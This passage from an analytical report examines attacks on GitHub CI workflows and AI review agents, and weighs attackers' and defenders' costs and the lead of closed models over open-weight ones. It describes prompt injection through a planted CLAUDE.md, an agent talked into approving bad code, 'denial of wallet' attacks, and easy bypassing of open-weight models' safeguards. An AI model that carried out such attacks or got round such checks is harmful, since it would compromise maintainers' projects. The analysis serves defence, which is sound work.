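Attackers lose little when an attempt fails because their accounts are disposable. Wiz found that the last prt-scan account opened its first malicious pull request two minutes after the attacker created it. In March, a replacement account appeared 11 hours after the first one stopped. GitHub could limit what new accounts may do, but that would inconvenience honest newcomers and make stolen accounts, of which the wfx-loot attacker already had 4,837, more valuable.

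A failed attack still reveals some information about the attacker. Researchers connected the prt-scan accounts through their similar pull requests, and the failed first attempt at Datadog alerted its staff. This exposure matters little to someone using a well-known trick on hobby projects, but much more to someone with a new method, because one clumsy attempt may make the method unusable everywhere.

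Public logs help an attacker correct mistakes, but they also helped Sharma reconstruct most of the hackerbot-claw campaign. Projects could hide the logs from strangers, but honest contributors need them to see why their tests failed.

Slow repair is the attackers' most dependable advantage. By November, maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported to them. Even a finished repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used the model GLM 5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

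Repairing a workflow often leaves no such gap, because new pull_request_target runs use the fix once a maintainer merges it into the default branch, and no user has to install anything. There is still a gap when the flaw exists in many copies, such as on old release branches, in workflows copied from a faulty template, or on GitLab servers that customers run themselves.

### What favours defenders

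Only GitHub can change its defaults, so individual maintainers depend on it to do so well. The risk of breaking honest projects limits how quickly GitHub can tighten them. According to GitHub's documentation, AI Scan, one of its newer protections, does not run on pull requests from forks, and projects cannot yet use its findings to block a merge. Most changes from strangers arrive from forks, so AI Scan leaves most of them unchecked before a merge.

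Defenders can also see private information. Hamsen and colleagues describe how, after the attack on Datadog, staff used GitHub's audit logs and the organisation's settings to find out which secrets the workflow could reach, what its token could do, and whether the attacker could have replaced any code or releases. An outsider learns much of this only after getting code to run. Before the attack, Datadog had also used its inside knowledge to remove unused secrets from thousands of repositories.

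A defender's private information helps only if somebody acts on it. LiteLLM, for example, knew about its leaked key for months. An attacker who steals an administrator's token may also be able to read the same settings as the defender, and can sometimes delete the evidence.

Requiring a person's approval is only as good a defence as that person's judgement. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attacks on AI agents in real GitHub workflows. They point out that a maintainer blocks an attack by refusing to let the agent run, but that approving the run brings the danger back.

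Attackers and careless users can also exhaust maintainers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that people now use agents to find possible flaws and submit them automatically. Robinson told Axios that many of these people cannot answer maintainers' follow-up questions. Lamb and colleagues concluded that even Datadog, which has paid security staff, could not expand manual review fast enough.

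Approval works better for rare and important events. A project that publishes monthly has 12 releases a year to approve, so its maintainers can review each one carefully. They are much less likely to do that for every pull request.

Limiting what a break-in can reach is the most reliable of these advantages, because it still works when every earlier defence has failed. Isbarov and colleagues measured several limits on nine of their attacks and five ordinary reviewing tasks:

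| Protection | Ordinary tasks that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Keeping the workflow token out of the checked-out folder | 5 | 6 |
| The same, with fewer tools and no Markdown files from the pull request | 4 | 2 |
| Running the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All of these | 3 | 0 |

The first protection takes one line and doesn't reduce usefulness, so every project should use it. Removing the Markdown files keeps out planted instructions like the altered `CLAUDE.md` at ambient-code/platform. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but it also denies automated review to the outsiders whose code most needs it.

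Limits on credentials and tools do not stop every attack. One of the two attacks that survived the third set of protections persuaded the agent to approve bad code, which required no credential. Some jobs also need powerful permissions to work, such as a release workflow, which must be able to publish a release.

### A simple model of compromise rates

A short formula helps to compare some of these advantages. If attackers make A attempts a day, a share w of the targets is weak, and an attempt on a weak target succeeds with probability s, then:

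new compromises per day = A × w × s

For prt-scan, w × s was somewhere below 10 per cent. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | Attempts a day | Weak targets | Success against a weak target | Compromises a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| A new default removes 90% of weak targets | 100 | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
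| Both changes | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |

If attackers make ten times as many attempts and GitHub introduces a default setting that removes 90 per cent of weak targets, the two changes cancel out. Attackers can increase their attempts again the next month with little effort, while GitHub would need another default that removes 90 per cent of the remaining weak targets. This apparent disadvantage for defenders assumes that attackers choose targets at random and never run out of them.

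Suppose instead that there are 100,000 projects and the attacker reads each workflow first, and so targets only weak ones. If the attacker makes 1,000 attempts a day and half succeed, it breaks into 500 projects a day both before and after the new default. Before the default, the attacker takes ten days to try all 10,000 weak projects and breaks into 5,000. Afterwards, only 1,000 weak projects remain, so the attacker tries them all in a day and breaks into 500. A default may therefore not slow a well-informed attacker at first, yet still prevent nine tenths of the break-ins.

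An attacker with valid credentials needs a different formula. If the attacker tries T stolen tokens a day, a share v still works, and each working token opens n repositories on average, then:

new compromises per day = T × v × n

With 200 tokens, half of them valid and each opening five repositories, the attacker reaches 500 repositories a day. A tenfold rise in the number of malicious pull requests or a 90 per cent fall in the share of weak workflows would not change this figure, because neither is part of the formula. Cancelling old tokens until only 5 per cent still work would reduce the figure to 50, and limiting each token to one repository would reduce it to 100.

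The two formulas are connected because attackers steal some tokens by breaking into weak workflows. A better default therefore reduces the number of newly stolen tokens, but it does not affect those that malware takes from programmers' own computers, which is probably where GhostAction got most of its tokens.

### What each side pays

Claude's second review of hackerbot-claw's pull requests at ambient-code/platform cost $0.39. At that price, a company with 10,000 pull requests a week, about as many as Datadog, would pay $3,900 a week. Other prices give very different totals:

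| Type of review | Price per review | Cost of 10,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog's two-stage check, for a package of median size | $0.025 | $250 |
| Claude Code's second review at ambient-code/platform | $0.39 | $3,900 |
| Anthropic's Code Review service | $15 to $25 | $150,000 to $250,000 |

The last price comes from *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request* by Codacy, which sells a competing product. Anthropic's service also looks for ordinary bugs, so a company that wants only a security check would waste money buying it for every change.

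Even $3,900 a week is much less than human review would cost. At five minutes each, 10,000 pull requests would take people 833 hours to review, which is a full week's work for about 21 people. A volunteer project with 20 pull requests a week would pay about $400 a year at $0.39 each. That is a trivial expense for a company, but it might be noticeable to a volunteer who earns nothing from the project.

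Attackers' costs are harder to establish, because no attacker has published accounts. Yang and colleagues had AI attackers hide flaws in real libraries, and report that a typical attack in a long project history took tens of thousands of output tokens. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million, 50,000 output tokens would cost $1.50, plus the cost of everything the model read. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar cost, under $2 per attempt, for rewriting a description until a reviewer approved the change.

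AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a wider range of costs for general hacking exercises. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. Exploiting a familiar workflow mistake is probably easier than many of these exercises. Attackers with stolen model keys pay nothing, and prt-scan's code also searched for such keys.

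An attack and a review cost similar amounts, but the defender spends more overall because it also has to review every honest change. If 5 of the 10,000 weekly pull requests were malicious, a company paying $0.39 per review would spend $780 for each attack it examined, while the attacker might spend $2. A large company can easily justify this if the reviews prevent one serious break-in every few years.

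Attackers can also raise the defender's costs. Doutre and colleagues estimate that, for a median package, the first stage of Datadog's check costs 1.6 cents and the second 17 cents. They assume that only 5 per cent of packages reach the second stage, so the average cost is 2.5 cents per package. If an attacker made every submission look suspicious, the average would rise to 18.6 cents. Isbarov and colleagues call such an attack "denial of wallet", and restricting the agent's tools did not stop it. A spending limit would stop it, but might delay the review of honest contributions.

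### Who gets the strongest models first

Defenders can get some of the strongest models before the public. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Forrester reports that Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, to 12 founding partners of Project Glasswing and 40 other organisations it had vetted.

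This head start lasts until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Three groups have estimated how long that takes:

- Epoch AI (October 2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.
- AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.
- Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, as reported by The Decoder.

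The groups used different tests and models, so Epoch AI's slightly longer estimate does not show that the gap is growing again. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated network attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Neither kind of test had defenders who fought back.

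In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models still lag by six or seven months, they would have reached similar abilities in October or November, so attackers may already have them. AISI warned, however, that its results could not predict this.

The head start ended earlier for common workflow mistakes. The hackerbot-claw account named Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, and AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, got as far as Opus 4.5 in the simulated attack. An attacker could therefore probably run a similar campaign with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, where no company could monitor it or cut it off. Early access is still useful against harder-to-find flaws, such as the one Wiz discovered in GitHub's own servers.

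Yang and colleagues found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, was already the most successful attacker when Claude Sonnet 5 was the reviewer. It ended with a working attack in 17 per cent of its opportunities, while no closed model exceeded 11 per cent. Its lead was not statistically significant against the other two reviewers.

Refusals limited how often some closed models attacked. Sonnet 5 refused 22 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Opus 4.8 refused 15 per cent, but GLM 5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol almost never refused. The researchers had told every model that it was being tested, so a criminal may see different rates.

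Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits even with its safeguards in place, and noted that anyone who hosts such a model can bypass them. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but usually complied when asked again.

Z.ai delayed the release of its GLM-5.3 model's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers often take months to repair a workflow, so the delay would have made almost no difference to them.

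Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agrees with the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. Six months of early access is still long enough to find and repair many flaws, but it mostly benefits organisations that Anthropic or OpenAI has approved. Small projects may gain more from open-weight models, which they can use without approval.

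### What researchers of the balance argue

Scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative advantages of attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it compares how much each side must invest to win. The paper focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new technology. Many open-source projects fit that description, especially ones whose maintainer has lost interest.

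The case that attackers have the advantage rests largely on speed and on how much each side's mistakes matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI could carry out attacks in minutes instead of weeks, before people can respond, while many organisations still struggle with basic security. The attack on Datadog fits the claim about speed, since the command ran within seconds. But CI attacks were fast before language models existed, because the victim's own system runs the code automatically. AI speeds up finding targets and preparing attacks more than it speeds up the break-in itself.

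The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical industries need reliable tools and lack standard ways to check the quality of AI products, whereas attackers can use whatever works. The same difference applies in CI, where an automated reviewer that wrongly blocks one change in a hundred annoys everyone who uses it, but an attack tool that fails 90 times in a hundred can still be worth running.

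The same report says that AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or more widespread, and that better detection may explain part of the apparent rise. Both points apply to the campaigns on GitHub. The first helps defenders, because a platform can block a familiar method for all its users, as GitHub has done with the most common unsafe checkouts.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides the best experimental evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers. It describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other while defending identical systems. Attack had no significant advantage over defence when a repair counted as successful only if the service kept running.

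That result carries over best to a company whose staff can repair their own workflows immediately, because each agent in the contest had a system to defend and permission to change it. On GitHub, by contrast, one attacker can try thousands of projects, many of which nobody is watching, and a researcher who finds a flaw usually cannot repair it. The contests also used models from 2025 or earlier.

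*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than which side the balance favours. It notes that people use the term for several things, including damage, difficulty and stability. In CI, the choice of measure can reverse the answer. The prt-scan attack had a low success rate but achieved more break-ins than hackerbot-claw.

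*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also summarises work by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to create more products to defend, and more complex ones, but also to help people design safer systems. The number of products to defend is already growing in CI. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that used Claude Code's action when they wrote about the February attack. By September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to it. Some of the difference may come from how each group searched, but strangers clearly have many more agents to attack.

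Garfinkel and Dafoe asked in 2019 what happens when both sides invest more. A simple calculation shows why the answer may change as tools improve. Suppose attackers and defenders search independently with equally good tools, and each side finds a share x of all flaws. If defenders repair everything they find before anyone attacks, attackers can exploit a share x × (1 − x) of all flaws. If defenders repair only a share q of what they find, that share becomes x × (1 − qx).

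| Share of flaws each side finds | Exploitable if defenders repair everything they find | Exploitable if they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% | 80% |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. This shift happens only if the repair rate is above one half. At a rate of 12 per cent, as in Project Glasswing, better tools keep helping attackers. In practice, both sides tend to find the same easy flaws first, which helps defenders only if they repair those flaws in time.

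The calculation assumes that each flaw is repaired separately, which suits ordinary software better than CI. Thousands of projects share the same few workflow mistakes, and changing a default can fix most instances of a mistake at once. For those mistakes, q can rise from a few per cent to well over half in a day, even if no maintainer responds.
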